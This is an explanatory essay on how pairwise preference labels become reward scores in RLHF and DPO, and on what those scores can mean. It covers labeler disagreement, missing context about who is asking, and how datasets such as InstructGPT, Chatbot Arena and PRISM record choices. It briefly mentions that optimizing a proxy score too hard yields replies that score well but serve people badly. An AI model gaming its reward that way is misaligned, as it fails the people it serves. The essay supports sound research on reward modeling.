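# The meaning of reward scores learned from context-free preference labels

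## How pairwise labels become reward scores

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number, the reward score. Developers of AI assistants train it on people's choices between pairs of replies, then use its scores to train the assistant. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and said it had trained the model with RLHF.

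A pairwise label records which of two replies a person, called a labeler, chose. Often the labeler sees only the prompt and the two replies, and isn't told who asked, what the reply is for or which standard to judge by. Such labels are context-free, and a score fitted to them is easy to compute but much harder to interpret. They are context-free only to a degree, since most labeling projects come with some written instructions.

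In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a reward for some of them, and shifts toward the actions that earned more. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. That rule is easy to write down, but nobody has managed to write a comparable one for a good answer to a question, so RLHF uses a model of people's choices instead. Early experiments in 2017 applied the idea to Atari games. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the mathematics to control engineering, where success is clearly defined. They see the main risk in applying it to language, where success often has no clear definition.

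OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose methods ChatGPT adopted, in three stages. It started with a base model, a network that has learned to continue text. (Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?") OpenAI first fine-tuned the model on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions with good replies, after which it answered questions instead of adding to them. Next, OpenAI sampled the model's replies to 33,000 prompts, had labelers compare them in pairs, and fit a reward model to the comparisons. In the last stage, the language model wrote replies to another set of prompts, 31,000 in total. The reward model scored each reply, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

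### Two answers about the sky

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, give the example of two replies to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" One begins "Light from the sun..." and gives the scientific account. The other begins "Imagine a flashlight..." and explains by analogy. The first reply is better if the prompt also says "Be scientific", and the second is better if it says "Explain like I'm five". A labeler who sees only the question must still choose between them, unless the interface allows ties.

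The same question comes up in real rating work. *ELI-Why* (2025), a study of how useful model-written explanations are for teaching, asked raters to judge explanations of why the sky is blue. One sample judgment places a reply about waves and scattering below high-school level, and another assigns a reply that cites Rayleigh scattering and absorption by ozone to physics specialists. Asking raters whom an explanation suits gives them a definite question to answer. Pairwise labels come from asking them which explanation is better, which is a different question.

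To produce a preference label, a labeler reads a conversation with two candidate replies and marks a preference on a scale. In Anthropic's early work, the scale had eight points and no midpoint. Developers then reduced the mark to a plain choice for training, which discarded the strength of the preference. Each resulting training example contains a prompt, a chosen reply and a rejected one. Lambert points out that the chosen reply need not be correct, since the labeler only preferred it to the alternative, and both may be right or both wrong. The labels are also expensive to collect. Lambert puts a fairly small contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, with deliveries spread over some six weeks.

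### From choices to a number

Developers usually build the reward model by adding a small layer to the language model from the first stage. A language model normally outputs probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), but the added layer takes the network's internal state at the end of the reply and outputs a single number. The network processes each reply separately, together with the prompt, so the scientific reply has no effect on the flashlight reply's score.

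The link between these numbers and the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how choices come about. Each option has a positive strength p, and the chance that a person picks option A over option B is A's share of the total:

P(A over B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

A reply of strength 4 beats a reply of strength 1 four times out of five. Strengths have to stay positive, which is awkward for a network that can output any number, so Lambert follows the usual practice of writing each strength as an exponential, p = exp(r), where r is the reward score. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) then gives

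P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid, or logistic function, is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to both does not change the prediction.

Training then looks for scores that make the collected labels as probable as possible. For each label it computes a loss, a quantity that the training algorithm tries to make small:

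loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

A few values show how this behaves. The gap is A's score minus B's, and the logarithm is the natural one.

| Score gap | Predicted chance that labelers choose A | Loss if the labeler chose A | Loss if the labeler chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Confident predictions reduce the loss only a little when they are right and increase it a lot when they are wrong, which keeps the gap between scores from growing without limit wherever labelers disagree. Suppose 100 labelers compare the two sky replies without knowing who is asking, and 80 of them choose the flashlight reply. With equal scores, the average loss is 0.69. If the flashlight reply leads by 3, the average is still 0.65, because each of the 20 labels for the other reply now has a loss of 3.05.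 The average is lowest, at 0.50, when the lead is 1.39, because the predicted share of choices then matches the actual one.

Such a split is plausible. Pitis and colleagues cite agreement rates between labelers as low as about 65% on choices of this kind, where random choice would give 50%. If labelers split in the same proportion on every pair of replies, 65% agreement would correspond to a split of about 77 to 23 and a score gap of roughly 1.2.

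Preference datasets rarely contain a hundred choices on one pair, however. They cover only a small part of the variety of prompts and replies, so the reward model has to generalize. It gives higher scores to text with features that tended to go with being chosen. The flashlight reply's score may therefore depend partly on labels for replies about volcanoes or tax returns, if the chosen replies there had the same friendly tone.

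### Training a language model on the scores

In the last stage the score becomes the thing to maximize, with a brake. The language model writes a whole reply, receives one score for it, and training pursues the objective

average reward score − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The number β controls the size of the penalty for this distance. Developers need the penalty because the score is a proxy for what they want, and training that optimizes it too hard produces replies that score well but serve people badly.

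In the exact solution to this objective, the trained model's probability for a reply is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If the two sky replies are the only options, the starting model gives each half the time, and the score gap is still 1.39, then with β at 1 the trained model gives the flashlight reply 80% of the time, as often as the labelers chose it. With β at 0.5, it does so 94% of the time. At 0.1, the odds are 4 to the tenth power, or about a million to one. Real training only approximates the exact solution, but the arithmetic shows how a four-to-one split among labelers can become practically one answer for everyone who asks, including physics students.

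Developers can also skip the separate reward model. The exact solution can be rearranged to give the score r in terms of the language model's own probabilities. It equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of a reply's trained probability to its starting probability, plus a constant that cancels when two replies to the same prompt are compared. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss lets developers train the language model directly on pairwise labels. This method, direct preference optimization (DPO), dates from May 2023, and many developers have used it or a variant, including those of Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3. Lambert stresses that DPO still learns a reward model, which is implicit in the language model. Whatever is unclear about the meaning of reward scores is therefore just as unclear with DPO, and harder to notice because no separate model outputs a score.

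### Human labels in 2026

When ChatGPT came out, RLHF was the main part of the training that followed a model's initial training on text. It is now one of several parts. Much of the recent growth has been in rewards that a program can check, such as whether a math answer is right or a piece of code passes its tests. Tülu 3 named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in late 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 made it widely known a few months later. R1's training still ends with a stage that combines checked rewards with reward models for general preferences.

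The sky replies show why that last part remains. Both can be accurate, and developers can't use a test suite to choose between them. *Lecture 8*, from the teaching material for Lambert's book, lists "Which explanation is clearer?" among the questions that have no right answer, so developers rely on preferences for them.

In AI feedback, a language model picks the better reply instead of a person, at far lower cost. According to Lambert, academic studies find that these labels perform about as well as human ones, but the leading companies still treat human preference data as a "competitive moat". How they mix the two in their latest models is not public. As of 2026, no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it, so outsiders can seldom check what the labelers knew about the purpose of a reply. Switching to AI labelers does not supply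 this missing information, because a language model that compares the two sky replies without a stated reader has no more information than a person does.

Whether people or AI models make the choices, the choices are converted into scores, which researchers describe in slightly different ways. Lambert describes reward models as measuring the quality of a text, but also describes their output as the relative likelihood that someone would choose it. Lambert and colleagues had earlier treated reward models as a target for optimization and declined to call them an accurate representation of human values. In the example, the flashlight reply scores 1.39 higher than the scientific one, based on 100 choices by people who did not know whether a child or a physicist was asking. This leaves open what a reader can learn about the reply from that number.

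## What a reward score could describe

The flashlight reply's lead of 1.39 has descriptive meaning if anyone who reports it makes a definite claim about the world that could be true or false. A thermometer reading has descriptive meaning because someone who reports 21 degrees makes a claim about the air in the room, and a better thermometer could show that the claim is wrong. The six points for a touchdown in American football lack it, since rule-makers chose the number to shape how teams play and it makes no sense to ask whether it is accurate. "Descriptive meaning" isn't an established term in research on reward models, and a score without it could still be useful, as touchdown points are.

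Papers on RLHF seldom state what a score is supposed to measure. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) points out that the Bradley-Terry model suits games between players, where results vary because the better player sometimes has a bad day. Treating replies as players requires explaining what corresponds to a bad day, and according to Sun and colleagues, the best-known RLHF papers don't explain this.

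### Choices, preferences and standards

The most modest possibility is that the score predicts labelers' choices. A lead of 1.39 then means that 80% of a certain group of labelers, shown the two sky replies under certain conditions, would choose the flashlight reply. A developer could check this by showing the same screen to another hundred people drawn from the same group. About 80 choices for the flashlight reply would support the prediction, and 55 would refute it. The prediction is incomplete without a named group and conditions. Lambert's description of scores as relative likelihoods fits this reading.

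On a more ambitious reading, the gap between two scores measures the strength of a preference, meaning how much more a person wants one reply than the other. Single choices don't show this. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. These choices don't show which preference is stronger. Strength matters when outcomes are uncertain, and gambles can test it. Suppose a parent prefers the flashlight reply to the scientific one, and the scientific one to no reply. If the first preference is stronger than the second, the parent should prefer a coin flip between the flashlight reply and no reply to getting the scientific reply for certain.

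Such a preference also has to exist before anyone asks about it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on survey research for signs that it does. A genuine preference tends to stay the same over time and when the question is reworded, to predict what the person does, and to fit with their related attitudes. Passing these tests does not show what the preference is about, because a labeler who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently, and so will one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive".

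The usual justification for putting preferences on a single scale is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. If a person's choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, the person acts as if maximizing the average of one number, called utility. The RLHF Book's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* states that essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences change during labeling, depend on framing, are sometimes circular, and have several dimensions.

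The score could also be a grade that measures how well a reply meets a stated standard, such as "a five-year-old can follow this". Whether the grade is correct depends on the reply and the standard, not on whether labelers like the reply. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a system built largely on this idea, without human preference labels. For each prompt, the system creates a written rubric and small programs that check hard requirements, then scores replies against both. A third component rates a reply's overall quality, which again raises the question of what "quality" means.

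These readings can give different results for the same people. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated how much seven qualities of AI replies mattered to them, then scored 29,347 replies from 21 models. People who gave a quality high priority favored replies from models that other participants saw as strong on it, but not replies that did better on a text measure designed to match it. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey never mentioned, were at least as closely associated with the scores as those text measures.

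The crude text measures may explain some of this mismatch. But a model that predicted every one of these ratings correctly might still measure factuality poorly. Participants had rated the importance of factuality at 89 out of 100 on average, close to the top of the list.

### What perfect data leave open

A single reward score means nothing by itself, even if a developer had a million labels for every pair of replies and the scores matched the labelers' choices almost exactly. Only the gaps between scores affect the predictions. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that developers could add the same amount to the score of every reply to a prompt, and choose a different amount for each prompt, without changing any predicted choice.

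This rules out comparing raw scores across prompts. In Zhao's words, a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device". If the flashlight reply scores 2 and a reply about tax returns scores 5, the scores don't show that the tax reply is better. Another reward model could add 10 to the score of every reply to the sky prompt, so that the flashlight reply scores 12, and fit the same labels equally well. The particular number a trained network outputs depends on accidents of training that the labels don't correct.

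Shifting the scores of all replies to a prompt by the same amount is harmless when training a language model with the usual penalty on distance from the starting model. The probabilities of all replies to a prompt must add up to one, and the rescaling that ensures this removes any shared amount. Developers could also put the scores for different prompts on a common scale by asking labelers to compare replies across prompts. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in comparing only replies to the same prompt. But a labeler would then have to decide whether an explanation of the sky is better than an explanation of a tax return, and it is even less clear what "better" means in that comparison.

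Score gaps between replies to the same prompt are better supported by the data, but different preferences among labelers can produce the same gap. Suppose 100 labelers compare the sky replies and split 50 to 50. The best-fitting gap is 0 whether all 100 found the replies equally good and picked one at random, or 50 are parents of small children who would always choose the flashlight reply and 50 are physics teachers who would never choose it.

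A gap of 0 correctly forecasts this group's choices in either case. As a measure of preference strength, it is correct for the indifferent labelers but wrong for every parent and teacher. Asking each person again would distinguish the two cases, because the indifferent labelers would switch about half the time and the parents and teachers would not. The lead of 1.39 is ambiguous in the same way. An 80 to 20 split could come from 100 people who each lean mildly toward the flashlight reply, or from 80 firm supporters and 20 firm opponents.

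Real datasets rarely allow this kind of check, because a reply in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modeling with a public arena where people compare chatbots, in which 130 models had taken part in more than 26,000 matches each on average.

Kaufmann and colleagues therefore looked for other evidence of how strong a preference is. They used MultiPref, a dataset with four labels for each comparison, and trained a reward model to give wider gaps to the comparisons on which labelers agreed more. This improved its result on a standard benchmark by 3 percentage points. Response times, which should be shorter for strong preferences, were useless on this dataset. Agreement is useful, but it describes a group rather than the strength of any one person's preference. The parents and the teachers agree as little as possible even though each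 of them has the strongest possible preference.

### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

When someone buys a lottery ticket and wins, the outcome is good, but the decision to buy probably wasn't, since lottery tickets cost more than they pay on average. A labeler with stable views who is asked whether this was good could answer either way, depending on whether they take the question to be about the outcome or the decision.

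*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when developers are wrong about how labelers choose. It focuses mainly on sequential control tasks, such as moving across a grid toward a goal, where labelers compare short stretches of behavior. Developers usually assume that people prefer the stretch that collects more reward. Knox and colleagues think people are more likely to compare how far each stretch falls short of the best available behavior, a quantity called regret.

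Suppose an agent on a grid loses one point for every step until it reaches the goal, which ends the task. One segment goes two steps straight toward the goal, and another goes two steps away from it. Both have a total reward of −2, so people who judged by accumulated reward would be indifferent between them. But the segment that moves away has a regret of 4, because the agent loses two points on the way out and will lose two more coming back, while the direct segment has a regret of 0. Most people would surely choose the direct segment.

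If people judge by regret and developers fit scores as though they judged by accumulated reward, the scores approximate a different quantity, the optimal advantage:

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

Here V\*(s) is the best total reward obtainable from situation s, and Q\*(s, a) is the total from taking action a and then acting as well as possible. The best action has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage. On the grid, a step toward the goal and a step away from it both have a reward of −1, but their advantages are 0 and −2, so developers who treat learned advantages as rewards are misinterpreting them.

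Mistaking advantages for rewards often does little damage. Knox and colleagues prove that if the advantages are exact, a system that treats them as rewards ends up with the same set of best behaviors. With estimated advantages, the arbitrary constant becomes a problem because it is added at every step. If some route that returns to its starting point has a positive total, the system does best by repeating it forever. If every such route has a negative total, the system will head for an ending even when it should keep going. In simulated grid tasks, the sign of these totals largely predicted whether the mistake helped or hurt.

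Standard RLHF for language models treats each reply as a complete task with a single step, so there are no rewards to sum across steps. Knox and colleagues show that in this case the two assumptions about labelers lead to the same training procedure. A developer can interpret the flashlight reply's score as its reward or as a measure of how far it falls short of the best possible reply. The labels fit both interpretations equally well, and the trained model is the same either way.

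### The argument against descriptive meaning

The sky example suggests a more general worry about scores learned from context-free labels. As an argument, it has four premises:

1. A score describes one quantity only if the people who gave the labels were answering one question.
2. A prompt and two replies, without further context, do not fix the question.
3. Different labelers settle on different questions.
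4. Training keeps no record of which question each labeler settled on.

If all four premises are true, a score learned from context-free labels does not describe one quantity. Premises 2 to 4 depend on how developers collect and use labels, and each can be partly true. Lambert and colleagues note that labelers generally get detailed instructions on what to prioritize, which weakens premise 2. The 65% agreement that Pitis and colleagues cite is consistent with premise 3 but does not establish it. Premise 4 seems true of the usual training example, which has no place for such a record.

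An experiment supports part of Premise 1, which concerns what it takes to describe something. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught participants the scoring rules of a delivery game on a grid, then asked them about pairs of paths, varying only the question. Some saw "Which path do you prefer?", others "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

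Asking about immediate outcomes shifted choices toward accumulated reward by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking about decision-making shifted them slightly toward regret, but that shift could be due to chance. Only nine people answered each version of the question, and the game has little to do with language. In a variant of the game with random events, a question meant to draw attention to one quantity significantly shifted choices toward another.

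A companion experiment with about 40 people per group had a clearer result. The researchers displayed either the accumulated reward or the regret beside each path, without telling participants to use it, and participants' choices became more consistent with whichever number they saw. All the participants had learned the same rules, so the display changed which quantity they based their choices on.

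The obvious reply to premise 1 is that an average over mixed questions is still a quantity. When people understand a poll question in different ways, the resulting percentage is still a fact about those people. Ghafouri and colleagues, who are generally critical of preference data, accept a version of this reply. They write that if a labeler chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, that is a weak preference with a definite size, and training on it can be defensible.

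This reply is right, and premise 1 is too strong. But the average depends on how many labelers picture each kind of asker. Some labelers might picture a small child asking about the sky, while the rest picture a physics student. In this example, 96% of those who picture a child choose the flashlight reply, compared with 32% of those who picture a student. The table shows the result for 100 labelers.

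| Picture a child | Picture a student | Choose the flashlight reply | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 96 | 3.18 |
| 75 | 25 | 80 | 1.39 |
| 25 | 75 | 48 | −0.08 |
| 0 | 100 | 32 | −0.75 |

The lead of 1.39 appears when three quarters of the labelers picture a child. When only one quarter do, the scientific reply comes out very slightly ahead, even though nobody has changed their mind about which reply suits whom. A different batch of prompts or a remark in the instructions might be enough to change the share who picture a child.

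Premise 1 would therefore be better if it allowed for mixtures. A score describes one quantity only if the labelers all answered the same question, or answered several in known proportions. When the proportions are known, the score is a good forecast of choices. Otherwise, it still forecasts what similar labelers would choose under the same conditions, but a developer can't tell which other groups or conditions the forecast extends to.

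Averaging supports the other two readings less well. The lead of 1.39 is not the strength of anyone's preference in the example, since each labeler had either a child or a student in mind. It might count as a grade against a mixed standard that gives some weight to children and some to students, but nobody chose those weights, and nobody can look them up to check the grade. Ghafouri and colleagues add two kinds of label that don't reflect even a weak preference. Some come from labelers who have no opinion, and others from labelers swayed by something irrelevant, such as the order of the replies on the screen. A forecast that includes both kinds can still be accurate, but it is then partly predicting guesses and the effects of irrelevant details.

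Another answer is that training doesn't need reward scores to describe anything. Lambert and colleagues summarize current practice as counting a reward model as good if the language model trained on it turns out well. Sun and colleagues argue more precisely that, to pick good replies, a reward model only has to put them in the right order. It doesn't have to predict the share of labelers who choose each one, and any transformation of the true scores that preserves their order will do.

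Only the order of the scores matters for procedures such as generating several replies and keeping the one with the highest score. The sizes of the gaps also matter in training with a penalty on distance from the starting model. Doubling every score preserves the order, but it has the same effect as halving the penalty weight β from 1 to 0.5, which raised the flashlight reply's share of the model's answers from 80% to 94%.

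The more serious difficulty with "the right order" is that it depends on who is asking. Sun and colleagues assume that every reply has a true score and that labelers make more mistakes when two true scores are close together. On that assumption, the 20 labelers who chose the scientific reply in the second row of the table were mistaken. But 17 of them pictured a physics student, and most people who picture a student make the same choice. Children and students need opposite orders, so a reward model given only the question must get the order wrong for one group.

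## Labels collected with and without a stated context

A labeler who knows that a five-year-old asked about the sky doesn't have to guess which reply is better. Developers could tell labelers who the user is, such as a child or a physics student, and what the reply is for, since the same student might want an answer to learn for an exam or one to read to a younger brother. Labelers also need a standard, such as accuracy, clarity or brevity, because even someone who knows the user and the purpose may wonder whether a charming but slightly wrong analogy is better than a dull, correct account. If developers state a standard, they usually do so in the labeling instructions, which may also say what kind of user to imagine.

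Labels are context-free only to a degree, because labelers can have some of this information without the rest. The prompt often supplies part of it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reprints a sample prompt from InstructGPT that starts with "ELI5" ("explain like I'm five") and asks what causes a lump in the chest during stress. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), about 26% of the prompts used to train the reward model contained an explicit constraint unrelated to safety, and about 8% were marked "ambiguous". The second figure probably understates how often missing context matters, because few people would mark a clear request like "Why is the sky blue?" as ambiguous, even though the best answer depends on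 who is asking.

### Judgments that further facts could reverse

Pitis and colleagues borrow the distinction between basic and non-basic value judgments from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. A judgment is basic if the person making it means it to hold in all conceivable circumstances. Otherwise it is non-basic, and further facts could reverse it. Pitis and colleagues think that many preference questions, perhaps most, ask for non-basic judgments. The better answer to a technical question may depend on the user's education, and the better answer to an etiquette question may depend on where the user lives.

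Their medical example works the same way. Suppose the prompt is "What does a high potassium result mean?" One reply explains in plain words that potassium affects the heartbeat and tells the reader to call their doctor today. Another lists likely causes, changes to look for on a heart trace, and treatments. A labeler who imagines a worried patient picks the plain reply, but would switch after learning that a doctor had asked. If the other reply had instead claimed that high potassium is always harmless, no fact about the user would change the choice, because that reply is worse for both patients and doctors. The same prompt can therefore lead to a basic or a non-basic judgment, depending on which replies the labeler compares.

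Context seems to matter less for arithmetic prompts, but it still matters when both replies are correct. If the prompt is "What is 17 times 24?", then "408" is better than "418" whoever is asking. A teacher writing a quiz might want 418 as a plausible wrong option, but that is a different request. When both replies give 408, the bare number suits someone filling in an invoice, but a pupil learning long multiplication needs the steps.

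Premise 2 of the argument against descriptive meaning is that a prompt and two replies do not determine the question. This is false for the comparison of 408 with 418 but true for the two sky replies. A reward model trained on both kinds of comparison could therefore have scores that mean something definite for arithmetic errors and much less for style.

### Recording many beliefs or applying one

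When a judgment depends on unstated facts, developers can let labelers differ or tell them what to assume. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach descriptive and the second prescriptive. Descriptive labeling encourages people to apply their own views, which produces something like a detailed opinion survey. In prescriptive labeling, the dataset's creators write down one belief and ask every labeler to apply it. Social media companies need prescriptive labels to enforce their content rules, which can be long. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages.

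To show the contrast, Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% |

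Asking about "criteria" and adding a short definition did not increase agreement. The labelers in that group seem to have applied their own views, much like those who were asked for their opinions. This matters for preference data because an instruction to choose the "more helpful" reply is closer to the short definition than to the detailed guidelines. High agreement shows that the labelers applied roughly the same standard, not that the guidelines are right about hate speech.

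Both approaches are hard to carry out. Guidelines never cover every case, so labelers must use their own judgment for the rest. A descriptive dataset needs a defined population and enough people per item to represent it, which Röttger and colleagues put at dozens or even hundreds. Reducing their answers to one label per item discards the information the survey was meant to collect. Röttger and colleagues thought most language datasets had ended up in between, neither surveying beliefs in a usable way nor applying one belief consistently.

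"Descriptive" here refers to how the labels are collected, and a score trained on them does not necessarily have descriptive meaning. Such a score can at most forecast a population's choices. A score trained on prescriptive labels may better deserve to be called descriptive, because it is a grade against a standard that anyone can look up.

*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) extended the distinction to data for training AI assistants. In the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's work, an empty signifier is a word without a fixed meaning, which different groups fill in for themselves. The paper treats "alignment" as such a word. Anyone who collects data to align a model has to replace the word with something people can label, so they must decide whether to ask about a broad goal or a named quality, and whether to define that goal or quality.

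| | Developers define it in detail | Labelers interpret it themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Broad goal | "Which summary is best?", with a guide to what makes a summary good | "Which reply is better?", as in Chatbot Arena |
| Named quality | Usefulness of answers to factual questions, with a training video and detailed instructions, as in OpenAI's WebGPT | "Which reply is more helpful?", as in Anthropic's data |

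The grid separates naming a quality from defining it, which are easy to confuse. Anthropic's question looks more precise than Chatbot Arena's because it names a quality, but it doesn't define that quality. The paper doesn't recommend one cell over the others, but it advises asking about broad goals when developers can't predict how people will use the model or can't say in advance what good performance involves.

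### Whose prompt the labeler judges

Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own prompts, chatting with a model about any text-based task they liked. At each turn they saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply. Anthropic kept the two sets of labels separate but later trained reward models on a mixture of both.

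Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, also bring their own questions. They see replies from two anonymous models and vote for one, or press "tie" or "both are bad". *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the total at over 3 million a little more than a year later. Participants in the PRISM dataset, who said which qualities matter to them before giving any ratings, wrote their own prompts too. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. Before each conversation, they chose whether to talk about anything they liked, something that reflected their values, or something controversial where they live.

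The people who gave the labels in these three projects had a context for their choices. Someone who asks Chatbot Arena why the sky is blue, with a child waiting for the answer, knows whom the reply is for. That context becomes hidden when developers store only the text and the choice. Anthropic's workers are a less clear case because they were paid to ask questions and may often have had no use for the answers.

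Customers wrote about 80% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, and OpenAI's contractors judged the replies. OpenAI told the contractors to infer what the writer wanted and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. The contractors could not see the context in which anyone would read a reply, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge, so a contractor given the sky question had only its wording to go on.

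For Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), labelers also compared replies to prompts they didn't write. Three to five people judged most pairs, while many preference datasets have one judge per pair.

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, June 2026) gives labelers much more context. It covers only AI agents that send messages or take other actions for a user and may reveal private details. Whether a detail is private depends on who receives it. For example, the date of an employee's surgery belongs in a message to the person arranging sick leave, but not in one to the whole team. Labelers therefore see a story of a few sentences, the user's instruction, and two actions that an agent might take. Language models invented the stories, so the labelers are still judging for somebody else, but they don't have to imagine the situation from nothing.

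Even this context was incomplete, because the labelers did not see the emails, calendars and other sources the agent had consulted. When they marked an action as omitting something relevant, they were largely relying on what the other action included. If both actions left out the same important fact, a labeler was unlikely to notice.

### How far developers define "better"

Bai and colleagues write that they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" as they saw fit, which is why the grid places Anthropic's data where it does. This statement also supports the data's reputation for leaving the term undefined. But workers on the helpfulness task could open a page of longer instructions that defined much of what the term meant. According to these instructions, an assistant should be helpful in the way a friend or an expert would be, should be polite, should not pad the conversation, and should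 earn no credit for invented facts or web links. One worked example is a request for the cost of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. The instructions call an exact fare a terrible response because the model had no access to prices.

On the same page, Anthropic made helpfulness depend on the situation. A helpful reply might show empathy if the worker described a personal difficulty, and should be concise if the worker asked for something practical. Anthropic partly defined the standard, and as part of that definition it told workers to use what they knew about their own needs. The reward model received very little of that knowledge unless the worker had typed it into the chat.

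OpenAI changed its detailed labeling instructions during the InstructGPT project in a way that affects what the reward scores could mean. For the training labels, it told labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, since those were what the researchers really cared about. Suppose a user asks for help with something dangerous, and one reply complies while the other declines. The compliant reply could win in training and lose in the evaluation, even if the same labeler followed the instructions both times.

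OpenAI did not train on the stricter evaluation priorities because doing so would have required teaching the model to refuse some requests, and the right amount of refusal depends on the application. Even under the evaluation guide, a reply that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless could still win, unless the subject was a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. Because the training labels followed different priorities, InstructGPT's reward scores should not be read as grades against the evaluation guide.

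Nvidia's guidelines rank the criteria in a fixed order: following instructions, correctness, formatting, then clarity. If two replies are still tied, the shorter one wins. These rules probably favor the flashlight reply about the sky. Both replies answer the question correctly, so if their formatting is equally good, labelers would compare clarity and choose the one that is easier to understand. Labelers who follow the guidelines will agree with each other, and a score fitted to their choices would have a fairly definite meaning. But a physics student would still get the less useful reply, because a written standard can make labels consistent without making them right for a particular user.

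Chatbot Arena and PRISM deliberately let raters decide what makes a reply good. Chatbot Arena asked users only to compare replies, because Chiang and colleagues thought it too difficult to set one grading rubric for so many users. PRISM gave no guidelines so that it could record differences between people and cultures.

When labelers are given no standard, the one they apply can also change over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined about 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that had not changed in that time. In the fourteen pairs that came up often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The share also rose among returning voters, so a change in who was voting can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues controlled for the prompts' language,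 topic type and difficulty, though their data did not include the text of the prompts.

Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. The visitors had become harder to satisfy but had not changed their minds about which model was better. Their rising standards matter little for pairwise labels, which record only the comparison, but are a problem for anyone who wants to treat a label as evidence that a reply was good enough, because what counted as good enough in 2023 no longer did a year later.

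### What developers record with each choice

The projects also differ in what they store, apart from the prompts and replies.

| Dataset | What the labeler gives | What else developers record |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | A choice of the more helpful reply or, in the other task, the more harmful one | Which task it was, and the strength of the preference |
| InstructGPT | A ranking of four to nine replies | A quality rating from 1 to 7 for each reply, and yes-or-no marks for problems such as made-up content |
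| Chatbot Arena | A vote for one reply, "tie" or "both are bad" | The models, the time, a scrambled voter ID, the language, and tags for the type of prompt |
| PRISM | A slider position between "Terrible" and "Perfect" for each of up to four replies | A profile of the participant, what they value in an AI model, and feedback on the conversation |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | One of six degrees of preference, or "neither response is valid" | Ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and a written justification |
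| PrivacyAlign | A choice between two actions | The story and instruction, marks for leaks and omissions, and a written reason |

PRISM has a great deal of information about the user but no shared standard, while HelpSteer2-Preference has a standard but no information about the user. Either could help someone work out what a label was based on, though in different ways. A profile that says a participant is a teacher doesn't show whether the participant was asking on behalf of a class.

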